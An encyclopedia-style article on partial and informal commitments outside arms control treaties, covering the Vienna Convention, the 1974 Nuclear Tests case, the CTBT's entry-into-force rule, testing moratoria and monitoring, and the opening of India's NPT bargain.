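# Partial and informal commitments by states and companies outside arms control and AI agreements

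## What it means to commit without joining

A partial commitment is a promise by a state, an armed group or a company to follow some of the rules of an agreement it has not joined. Such promises have a long history in arms control, where states agree to limit the weapons they develop, hold, sell or use, and they are now also made in connection with agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). A government may halt an activity but keep the right to resume it. It may open only some facilities to inspectors, or make a separate deal with one powerful member of the agreement. A company may sign only one chapter of a code of conduct.

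The value of such a promise depends on what would happen without it. Full membership usually looks better in principle, but the outsider has refused it or cannot have it, so the realistic comparison is often with no promise at all. However, a promise that requires little of an outsider may give it the good name of a member without the burdens, and so remove a reason to join.

### From signature to legal duty

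The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980, sets the rules for states' obligations under a treaty. Negotiators first adopt a text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless they choose another rule, so the conference may adopt a text that a minority voted against.

Signature comes next. A signature can bind a state at once in routine bilateral business, but more important treaties normally require ratification, the act by which a state formally tells the other states that it consents to be bound. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs. A state that never signed can often accede instead, which has the same legal effect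 as ratification.

A treaty may not be in force even after a state has ratified it. Most multilateral treaties enter into force only after a fixed number of states consent, and some also require consent from a particular category of states. If a treaty doesn't specify when it enters into force, every negotiating state has to consent first. A state that has ratified or acceded becomes a party only once the treaty is in force for it. A signatory is any state that has signed, whether or not it has ratified, so a state that has signed but not ratified is a signatory but not a party. Voluntary codes also use the word "signatory" for companies that sign them.

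A state's duties grow with each step toward joining a treaty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory that has not yet ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", though lawyers can disagree at length about which acts would do that. It need not file reports or admit inspectors. The same interim duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, as long as the wait is not unduly long. Once a state is a party, it must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

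A signatory can also end the interim duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García et al., 2026) describes a rare instance. In April 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on weapons sales that the country had signed but never ratified. Commentators called this "unsigning".

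A simpler rule applies to states that have neither signed nor joined a treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning a state that is not a party, without its consent. Under Article 35, an obligation arises only if the parties intended the provision to create one and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. For a right, Article 36 presumes assent until the state indicates otherwise. If a treaty opens a canal to the ships of all nations, a third state can send its ships through without signing anything, provided it follows the treaty's conditions of passage. Once a third state has accepted an obligation, Article 37 allows it to be revoked or changed only with the consent of the parties and the third state, unless they had agreed otherwise. Article 38 also allows for a treaty rule to bind third states if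 it becomes customary law.

A state therefore cannot become a party to half a treaty by announcing that it accepts half. Under Article 17 of the Convention, consent to part of a treaty takes effect only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. A state that wants to join with exceptions can try a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies certain provisions for that state, but some treaties prohibit reservations and none may contradict the treaty's object and purpose. Without joining, a state can accept an obligation in writing under Article 35, conclude a separate agreement, issue a unilateral declaration (which is legally binding under some conditions), or make a political commitment, a promise that it does not intend to be legally binding. Armed groups and companies have fewer options because the Convention covers only treaties between states.

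### How a promise can fall short

Partial commitments differ from membership in what they cover, what legal form they take, who can check them, and what conditions they depend on.

The easiest way to see that a commitment is partial is by its scope. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, distinguish controls on access to a technology, on developing and producing weapons, on the quantity a state may hold, and on use in war. An outsider can accept one of these and refuse the others, for instance by ending exports while continuing production. Some treaties include this choice. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has an optional protocol with further obligations, which states ratify separately, so a state can accept the covenant's general rules without them.

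According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers was deliberately made as a political agreement, so the American government did not need a ratification vote in the Senate. That choice made the deal possible, but it also meant the next president could leave without having to withdraw from a treaty.

The clearest recent example of limits continuing without inspections is New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons and whose term ran to 2026. Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that both governments still said they would keep to the numerical limits. These remained declared policy, but each side lost much of its ability to confirm that the other was observing them. Although Russia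 was a party to the treaty, what remained after the suspension was the kind of promise that outsiders often make.

A conditional commitment depends on what others do. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. After the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, Iran at first kept to the limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, confirmed this in its reports. Iran then reduced its compliance as the sanctions tightened. Scharre and Lamberth consider this kind of reciprocity central to arms control, and argue that in wartime, fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies where international disapproval does not.

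Outsiders may learn more from a legally weak commitment with inspectors than from a legally strong one without them. Two examples in Wasil and colleagues count against ranking commitments by legal form, with treaties at the top. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty with no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program under it until defectors exposed the work. The Iran deal was not legally binding, but it gave the IAEA extensive access.

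### Why outsiders stay outside

Some states stay out of a treaty because they can benefit from it without joining. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, explains the problem in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A global public good, such as an intact ozone layer, benefits every country whether or not it pays, so each has an incentive to let the others pay. A government can tax and regulate free riders within its own country, but no authority can do the same to countries. An international agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to stay in and comply.

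The temptation is stronger in some fields than in others. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) distinguishes between benefits that members can withhold from outsiders and benefits that they cannot. A state can charge lower tariffs on goods from members than on goods from outsiders. But if it destroys its biological weapons, its neighbors are safer whether or not they have joined the agreement. Much of arms control provides benefits of this second kind.

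Objectors, by contrast, would refuse the terms even if everyone else accepted them, because they find the terms too burdensome or wrong. For weapons, the main burden is military. Scharre and Lamberth rank a weapon's military value above every other influence on whether states want to control it. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, trace part of the difficulty to the treaty form. A multilateral treaty offers all states the same agreement however burdensome compliance is for each, so its terms are too demanding for some and give others inducements they don't need. Separate bilateral agreements can fit each state's circumstances, but they require many more negotiations.

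Other outsiders would join a treaty if they could. A state can accede only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties later agree to it, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of select depositary terms*. A treaty may also limit accession to a list of states. Armed groups and companies cannot join any treaty between states.

The reason for staying out of an agreement affects what a partial promise is likely to contain. A free rider has a strong incentive to promise only what it was going to do anyway. An objector may sincerely accept the rules it does not mind, but pressing it to accept the others will achieve little unless the terms change. An outsider barred from joining may accept all the rules and want recognition in return. These cases are hard to tell apart because few governments admit to free riding and almost any government can produce an objection. A government's conduct is better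 evidence of its reasons than its statements are. For example, a state that follows most of a treaty's rules even when they seriously disadvantage it, but refuses to follow one, probably does object to that one.

### Strict terms and wide membership

Scholars of treaty design usually hold that treaty-makers must soften the terms to bring in reluctant states. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recounts Barrett's 1994 prediction that environmental agreements would have either many members who promise little or a few who promise a lot.

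A model by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, which Gilligan reconstructs, shows why an agreement with fewer members can be stricter. Eleven states are numbered from one, which wants the least pollution, to eleven, which wants the most. Those that join set a single pollution limit for all members by majority vote. The middle member's preferred limit wins because no other limit can beat it in a head-to-head vote. If all eleven join, state six's preference sets the limit. If only the first five join, state three's does, and the limit is much stricter. The smaller group cooperates more deeply but gets no cooperation from the six states left out.

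Gilligan objects that the result depends on the single limit. In his own model, states bargain over a treaty that can set a different level for each of them, and the trade-off disappears because adding a reluctant state no longer forces the others to relax their limits. Some real treaties work this way, such as the Kyoto Protocol, which set separate greenhouse gas targets for its members. The objection is less useful for weapons bans, which set the same level, zero, for everyone. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off holds in such cases. Partial commitments offer a way around it. An outsider can pledge to follow some of a ban's rules, in effect settling at its own level, while the text for members stays as strict as before.

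Evidence from treaties suggests that only some kinds of strict terms deter states from joining. Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* They expected specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement all to reduce participation, but only specific obligations did. Provisions for assistance and for settling disputes were associated with higher participation. Some security agreements also offer help to members. Wasil and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspectorate supports peaceful chemistry and that the IAEA supports civilian nuclear energy. Environmental treaties are still an imperfect guide to weapons agreements, because weapons inspectors may see things that a military wants to keep secret.

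Dilution can also go too far. Downs and his colleagues, quoted in Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, judged that an agreement on the Mediterranean won consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction. Barrett makes a similar criticism of Kyoto in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, where he writes that negotiators diluted the treaty to attract members and still failed to give key countries a reason to take part. But Barrett (2018) also shows that, under a somewhat weaker assumption about rationality, countries will often do better with a modest treaty that everyone joins than with a demanding one that only some do.

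Suppose the world carries out 100 units of a harmful activity. A strict treaty attracts states responsible for 60 units and halves their activity, which removes 30 units. A mild treaty attracts states responsible for 90 units and reduces their activity by a fifth, which removes 18. The strict treaty achieves the larger cut among its members, but its overall advantage depends on what the states responsible for the other 40 units do.

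| Arrangement | Cut by members | Change among outsiders | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild treaty, outsiders unchanged | 18 | 0 | 18% |
| Strict treaty, outsiders unchanged | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| Strict treaty, outsiders cut by 15% | 30 | 6 fewer | 36% |
| Strict treaty, outsiders expand by 25% | 30 | 10 more | 20% |

If members account for a share *m* of the activity and cut it by *d*, while outsiders cut theirs by *p* (negative if they expand), the total cut is *md* + (1 − *m*)*p*. The strict treaty's total cut falls to 18%, the same as the mild one's, if its outsiders expand by 30%, and to zero if they expand by 75%. The mild treaty's outsiders hold only 10 units, so their behavior matters a quarter as much as that of the strict treaty's outsiders.

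The value of the outsiders' pledge depends on what they would have done without it. If their activity would have stayed the same, the 15% pledge is worth 6 points. If they would have expanded by 25%, perhaps to take over business that the members gave up, it is worth 16 points, the whole difference between 20% and 36%. If they would have cut by 15% anyway, it is worth nothing. The outsiders' activity ends up at the same level in all three cases, so even a record of perfect compliance cannot show which one was true.

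### When one outsider can cause the whole harm

These sums assume that harm adds up, so each unit removed makes the world a little safer. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually made this assumption about public goods, but that other rules also matter in practice. Under his weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. A sea wall built in sections by different landowners protects the town only as well as its lowest section, so if nine owners out of ten build high and the tenth builds nothing, the town floods. Under the best-shot rule, the largest single contribution determines what everyone gets.

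Weapons that could cause a catastrophe in one use are close to the weakest-link case. If one state outside a treaty keeps a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic, the treaty does little to reduce the danger, even if its members hold 90% of the world's laboratories. A promise by that state to destroy half its stock would also help little, because the other half would be enough to start a pandemic. For these weapons, the percentages that indicated real progress in the table would mean almost no progress.

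Membership may still matter, because it can reduce the number of places where something might go wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nine of ten holders of such a weapon each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster over some period, the tenth has a 30% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is about 36%. A treaty that joins the nine and eliminates their risk lowers it to 30%. With no treaty, a partial commitment from the tenth that halves its own risk lowers it to about 22%. The single pledge therefore reduces the chance of disaster by more than twice as much as the treaty, even though the treaty has nine members.

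For such harms, who the outsider is and whether its promise makes the event less likely matter more than its share of the activity. Scharre and Lamberth make the related point that control is more feasible when only a few states need to agree, as with weapons that few can build, and that it matters which states support an agreement as well as how many.

### What a study of signatories can show

If strict terms keep states away, treaties with stricter terms might have more signatories that fail to ratify. During a two-day research sprint in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for this effect in a database of 128 arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They measured the "ratification gap", the share of a treaty's signatories that have not ratified it, and compared it with the number of verification mechanisms in each agreement (a stand-in for how intrusive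 the checking is), the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, and whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral.

None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. More verification was weakly correlated with a slightly smaller gap, and the researchers suggest that credible checks may build confidence among members. They attribute the delay itself to domestic politics. Ratification in the United States needs two-thirds of the Senate, which in 1999 rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests. In China, they point to strategic calculation and bargaining between ministries. They base this explanation on earlier literature and individual cases, because a null result on design cannot by itself show what causes the gap.

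The database puts the gap at 28% for the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty, but the researchers add that current United Nations records show 21 of 95 signatories (about 22%) and 25 of 143 (about 17%). The database also gives the Iran deal a gap of 100%, although nobody meant to ratify it. Counting verification mechanisms is a rough measure too, since one surprise inspection may worry a defense ministry more than five annual declarations. Because the study was quick and relied on this rough measure, its finding is best read as a failure to detect an effect. It agrees with what Bernauer and his colleagues found about monitoring in environmental treaties.

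The gap between signing and ratification, measured as the share of signatories that do not ratify, leaves out states that never signed. Suppose 100 states could join either of two treaties. The first has tough inspections, and 40 states sign and 36 ratify. The second has no inspections, and 90 sign and 81 ratify. The gap is 10% for both, so a researcher comparing them would find that inspections make no difference. But the first treaty's gap does not count the 50 states that stayed away from it and were willing to sign the second. Strict terms could even shrink the gap by discouraging half-hearted states from signing, which would produce the weak correlation in the Uppsala data without any gain in confidence. To find out whether strictness keeps states away, a study would have to start with every state that could have signed.

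## Nuclear tests by states outside the test-ban treaties

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and opened their treaty to other states. The treaty did not ban underground tests. France, which had exploded its first bomb three years earlier, refused to sign. In 1974 it became the standard example of a state that bound itself in law without joining a treaty, though it may never have intended to be bound.

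### What France said in 1974

From 1966 France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, mainly at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometers east of the Australian mainland. France was outside the 1963 treaty, so Australia and New Zealand had to rely on other legal arguments when they sued it in May 1973 at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. In the suit that led to *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), Australia asked the judges to order an end to the tests because fallout was landing on its territory. France answered that the fallout was negligible, denied that the Court had jurisdiction and stayed away from the hearings. In June 1973 the Court issued an interim order telling France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia, but France carried out two more series of tests.

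In 1974 French officials began to say that the atmospheric tests would end. In June the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground testing once that summer's tests were over. In a note to New Zealand two days later, France added that these tests would be the last of their kind "in the normal course of events", a qualification that left room for more atmospheric tests. In July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference he had made it clear that this round would be the last. The defense minister said in October that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that he had omitted the earlier qualification, he confirmed that he had.

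The Court asked whether France had already promised to stop atmospheric testing, and did not rule on whether the testing was lawful. In its view, a public promise legally binds a state that intends to be bound by it. The promise can be spoken or written, and no other state has to accept it or give anything in return. The obligation rests on good faith, because other governments may rely on what a state publicly says it will do. The Court added that judges should read such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom to act.

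The judges then treated the French president's words as acts of the French state and read his ministers' statements together with his. They found that France had bound itself and could not reverse its commitment at will, because it had addressed the whole world and must have expected other governments to rely on what it said. Since this gave Australia what it had sought, the Court held by nine votes to six that the claim no longer had any object, but it added that Australia could return to the Court if the basis of the judgment changed. A state can bind itself much more easily this way than through the written acceptance that Article 35 of the Vienna Convention requires.

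The weak point in the Court's reasoning is its finding that France intended to bind itself. Australia had asked France for an undertaking in January 1973, and France had declined. France maintained throughout that its tests broke no law, and in January 1974 it withdrew from the 1928 agreement on settling disputes that Australia had used to bring the case. A government that had just done that is unlikely to have wanted to take on a new legal duty through a press conference. Australia did not think France had taken one on either. Its attorney-general told the Senate in September 1974 that France was still reserving the right to test in the atmosphere, and that Australia had no legal protection. The Court answered that it had to form its own view, and it also had the French defense minister's firmer statement from October, after the attorney-general spoke. But it inferred France's intent partly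 from the reliance that France should have expected, and Australia, the state with the most reason to rely on the statements, had publicly said that it couldn't.

*Word Made Law*, a law-journal commentary on the Australian and New Zealand judgments, suggests that the judges may have preferred to find a promise because the nuclear powers might well have ignored a ruling against them. Another possible reason is that a majority might have decided that the 1963 treaty created no rights against states that had not signed it, which would have left France freer than before. If this is right, the judgments are better evidence of the judges' caution than of French intentions.

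France kept the promise as the Court had defined it. It never tested in the atmosphere again, but continued testing beneath its Pacific atolls until January 1996, with a pause from 1992 to 1995. When France resumed testing, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment covered only atmospheric tests. Chile also protested, and its statement about the second explosion of the new series is among the negotiating papers listed by the Conference on Disarmament (1996). France could already test underground when it made the promise, so giving up atmospheric tests may have been a small sacrifice. The legal form of the promise would have mattered only if a later French government had wanted to resume atmospheric tests.

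### The 44-state rule

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), negotiated in Geneva between 1994 and 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground. It enters into force only when all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. According to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, the list covers states that have nuclear weapons or could build them, and negotiators based it on IAEA data.

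It was sensible to require certain states to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. A state that gives up testing wants to know that its rivals will too, and a ban without India and Pakistan would have missed two of the states most likely to test next. But the requirement also let either country keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

India had wanted a test ban since 1954 but objected to this one. In the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996), Ambassador Prakash Shah complained that the text had no link to eliminating nuclear weapons within a fixed period. It also left the nuclear powers free to improve their weapons by non-explosive methods. India had asked for the preamble to include a commitment to time-bound disarmament, without specifying a date, but did not get it. At a June meeting described in the United Nations' *Disagreement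 Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996), India and Iran both warned that the ban no longer looked comprehensive or seemed aimed at worldwide disarmament.

Shah also objected to India being named among the states whose ratification the treaty required. By India's account, the negotiators rewrote the entry-into-force article in late June, after India had announced that it would not sign and had withdrawn its stations from the planned monitoring network. Shah called this "implied coercion" and said it had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto". India proposed copying the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed ratification by any 65 states, so that the test ban could enter into force without India, but the negotiators refused.

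The treaty's entry-into-force article did not legally bind India, but it meant that India's refusal to ratify would keep the treaty from taking effect for everyone else. This gave every supporter of the ban a reason to press India to join. The treaty also provides for conferences on how to speed up ratification if it is slow to enter into force. "Coercion" may be too strong a word for this, but India was right that the rule was meant to put pressure on it.

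American officials thought India's argument about procedure was a pretext. RFE/RL (1996) reported that when India announced on 20 August 1996 that it would block the consensus needed to send the text to the United Nations, the American negotiator Stephen Ledogar replied that India only wanted to keep its nuclear option. Ten days later Shah said that India had observed a voluntary moratorium since its first test in 1974 and that its opposition to the treaty signaled no change in that policy. India tested twenty months later, but a new government had come to power by then, so Shah may well have been sincere. Even so, India's later conduct fits Ledogar's explanation better than it fits a purely principled objection. India's proposal to use the chemical weapons rule fits both explanations, since it would have let the treaty go ahead while leaving India free to test.

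Australia got around the blocked consensus by taking the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The majority could therefore adopt the treaty over India's objection, but under the rule they had chosen, India or any other state on the list could still keep it from entering into force.

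A requirement that 44 states all ratify is very hard to meet, even when nearly all of them are willing. If each state had a 95% chance of ratifying within some period, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be about 10% (0.95^44). At 99% each, it would be 64%. Real governments don't decide independently, and some wait for each other.

Thirty years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, but it is not in force and so has no parties. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* lists the nine states that must still ratify it before it can enter into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

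Under the rule that India proposed, the treaty would have entered into force more than two decades ago. But its ban and inspections would have applied only to states that ratified it, so inspectors could have demanded access to most of the countries nobody suspects of testing and, given their present status, to none of the nine holdouts. Russia is a partial exception because it ratified in 2000 and only later revoked its ratification. To leave a treaty in force, it would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had led it to withdraw.

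### Promises in place of the treaty

Moratoria are now the main restraint on nuclear testing by states outside the test-ban treaties. Simon Cleobury, writing in 2024 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described a moratorium as a voluntary suspension that binds a state politically but not legally. The state can revoke it at any time, and it rarely comes with any means of verifying compliance.

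Only some of the five recognized nuclear powers' moratoria came before the treaty talks, although Cleobury says they all did. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France broke its moratorium during the talks. China kept testing until July 1996 and declared a halt only when the text was almost finished.

| State | Last declared test | Position on the 1996 treaty | Promise about testing |
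|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1990 (Soviet Union) | Ratified, then revoked in 2023 | None while the United States abstains |
| United States | 1992 | Signed | Moratorium since 1992, in doubt since October 2025 |
| China | 1996 | Signed | Moratorium since July 1996 |
| India | 1998 | Not signed | Moratorium since 1998 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Not signed | Moratorium since 1998 |
| North Korea | 2017 | Not signed | Halt declared in 2018, disowned in 2020 |

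India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and declared moratoria within weeks. They put both promises in a joint memorandum at Lahore in February 1999, but each kept the right to resume testing if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The test-ban treaty lets its members withdraw on almost the same grounds, though they must give notice, so the two countries' exit terms are not much looser than those of members. India later repeated its pledge as part of its civil nuclear deal with the United States. Both moratoria have held for 28 years, including during the Kargil war of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025.

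Cleobury argues that a moratorium gains value the longer a state keeps it, because breaking it does more political damage. The argument has some merit, but India ended its earlier moratorium without warning after 24 years. North Korea, by contrast, has not tested since Kim Jong Un said at the start of 2020 that he no longer felt bound by his halt on testing.

States that have signed the treaty also have an interim duty not to defeat its object and purpose. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization preparing for the treaty's entry into force, relies on this duty when he says 188 states have already committed themselves not to test. A full nuclear explosion would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of a test ban. However, the first Trump administration declined to ask the Senate again for its approval, and lawyers could disagree about whether that was a clear enough rejection of the treaty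 to end the duty for the United States. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, so they never took on the duty.

### Monitoring without consent

Most arms control inspections require the consent of the inspected state, but a nuclear explosion produces signals that cross borders even if the state responsible has made no commitments. In November 2026, Floyd told the Russian journalist Elena Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the treaty's monitoring network will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete, and that more than 90% of them were ready.

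The network uses four kinds of station. Seismic stations record waves traveling through the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Comparing when a signal reaches different stations shows where it came from. Explosions and earthquakes usually produce different patterns of waves, because an explosion pushes outward in every direction while in an earthquake rock slips along a fault. Only the fourth kind of station, which filters the air for radioactive particles and gases, can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one, and underground tests don't always leak enough of them to detect.

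North Korea is the best evidence that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network can detect tests by states outside the treaty. It has never signed, but according to Floyd's *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, the network detected every test the country declared, including the smallest. States without a current ratification also help run the network. Russia hosts 32 facilities, the second-largest share after the United States, and still sends their data to Vienna, where all signatories can use it.

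Floyd says the network can detect explosions of 500 tons of TNT or more anywhere in the world. Its designers had aimed for 1,000 tons, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000. But the treaty bans explosions of any size, and he concedes that the network will never detect those with yields close to zero.

A state could escape detection by keeping its test small, or by setting off a larger one in a big underground cavity so that less of the energy goes into the surrounding rock. This second method, called decoupling, reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70 in an American experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966. With that reduction, a 1,000-ton explosion would look like one of about 14 tons. But the cavity has to grow in proportion to the yield, and a large one is hard to dig in secret. It also has to hold in the radioactive gases.

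On 30 September 2026, the US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion imitated a decoupled test of the kind that China has allegedly carried out.

Earlier in 2026, the United States alleged that China had conducted a very small nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its former test site, in June 2020. China denies it. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in an October 2026 briefing that data from the treaty's network and other civilian seismic stations is inconclusive. Kommersant took Floyd's praise of the network to imply that it would have detected Russian and Chinese tests if there had been any. That can't be right for explosions below 500 tons, where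 a lack of evidence doesn't show that no test took place.

On-site inspectors might be able to settle such a case, but they cannot carry out inspections until the treaty is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practicing inspections in Namibia. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested a more modest step, in which the United States, Russia and China would observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. These experiments use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the detectors could confirm. States could do this voluntarily, without ratifying a treaty. Civil society groups had proposed something similar in 2005, and some governments called it premature.

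### How durable the moratoria are

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, but this changed less than it seemed to, because Russia remained a signatory and finished building its part of the monitoring network a month later. Moscow said that it wanted the same status as the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. It also said that it would not test as long as the United States did not, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, a Romanian news report from November 2026. The withdrawal therefore replaced a ratified commitment that was not yet in force with an openly conditional one.

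The United States posed a more serious challenge on 30 October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, his energy secretary quickly denied any plan to resume nuclear tests. Other officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or the subcritical experiments that the United States already conducts. The Council says he has not repeated the threat, but Kommersant says he has done so several times. In September 2026 Kimball said that the administration had taken no active steps toward explosive testing that year, but that he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

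President Putin responded that Russia would test if the United States did, and told his officials to prepare the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya in case that happened. Threats like this can help preserve a moratorium, because the first state to test loses the benefit of the others' restraint. But they also make each state's promise depend on what it believes other states are doing, which is hard to verify for small explosions. If the United States concludes that China has been testing below the threshold, "an equal basis" would seem to permit American tests, and Russia has promised to follow. All the moratoria could then end because of an event that may have been an earthquake.

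As of late 2026, no state had openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea in 2017. In November, Russia's envoy to the IAEA, Mikhail Ulyanov, called on the nuclear states to observe their moratoria strictly, but said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing. Later that month, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with what they had agreed.

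### Why the number of tests fell

States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year, and over half of them were American. In the thirty years since, states have carried out fewer than a dozen, or about one every three years. India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, carried out all of the declared tests after it opened for signature in 1996.

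Most of the fall in nuclear testing came before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. From 1993 to 1996 only France and China tested, 13 times between them, or about three times a year, which was more than 90% below the long-run average. The Cold War had ended, and the Soviet Union had closed its main test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, in 1991. The United States and Russia also had data from hundreds of earlier explosions and could maintain their weapons with computer models and subcritical experiments. India complained about this in 1996.

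The case that the treaty reduced testing is stronger for the last part of the decline. France and China each finished a series of tests as the negotiations were ending and then stopped, apparently to get the work done before a ban. If so, the approaching treaty ended their testing but may also have brought some of it forward. Since then, the treaty has given governments a standard to cite against anyone who tests and a monitoring network that makes all but the smallest explosions hard to hide.

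No signatory is known to have tested since signing, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that signing restrains states, because states that still wanted to test had good reason not to sign. India and Pakistan wanted to test and did not sign, yet they stopped after a single month of testing. Both had declared their tests sufficient and were under American sanctions. Either fact could explain why they stopped, and neither depended on the treaty being in force.

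## India's nuclear bargain outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1996 test ban cannot take effect without India, but the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, took effect without India in 1970. India cannot join the NPT without giving up its nuclear weapons. In negotiations between 2005 and 2008, it agreed instead to open part of its nuclear industry to inspectors, and in return the states that sell nuclear technology agreed to let it buy reactors and fuel.

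### Two classes of state

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and every other state counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Carl Robichaud explains in the magazine Asterisk that the nuclear-weapon states agreed not to share nuclear weapons technology. The non-nuclear-weapon states agreed not to acquire the weapons and to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material is not used in weapons. The nuclear-weapon states also promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, but without a timetable.

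India called the treaty discriminatory because it allowed nuclear weapons only to states that had tested one before 1967. This cutoff excluded India but included China, which had tested in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India also objected that only non-nuclear-weapon states had to open all their nuclear material to inspection. The treaty does make both distinctions. Its defenders reply that a later or movable cutoff would have rewarded states for testing.

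India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, more than seven years after the treaty's cutoff for nuclear-weapon states. It therefore still counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition, as Ramachandran (2005) points out, and could join only by disarming unless the members amended the treaty. India had objected to the treaty from the start, but after 1974 it could not have joined as a nuclear power even if it had wanted to.

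### The suppliers' answer to the 1974 test

India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology saw that their sales could help a buyer build a bomb. They first met in London to agree on common rules in November 1975, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The group they formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), is an informal export-control regime whose 48 members agree on what they will not sell and to whom. It decides by consensus, and each government applies the rules through its own laws.

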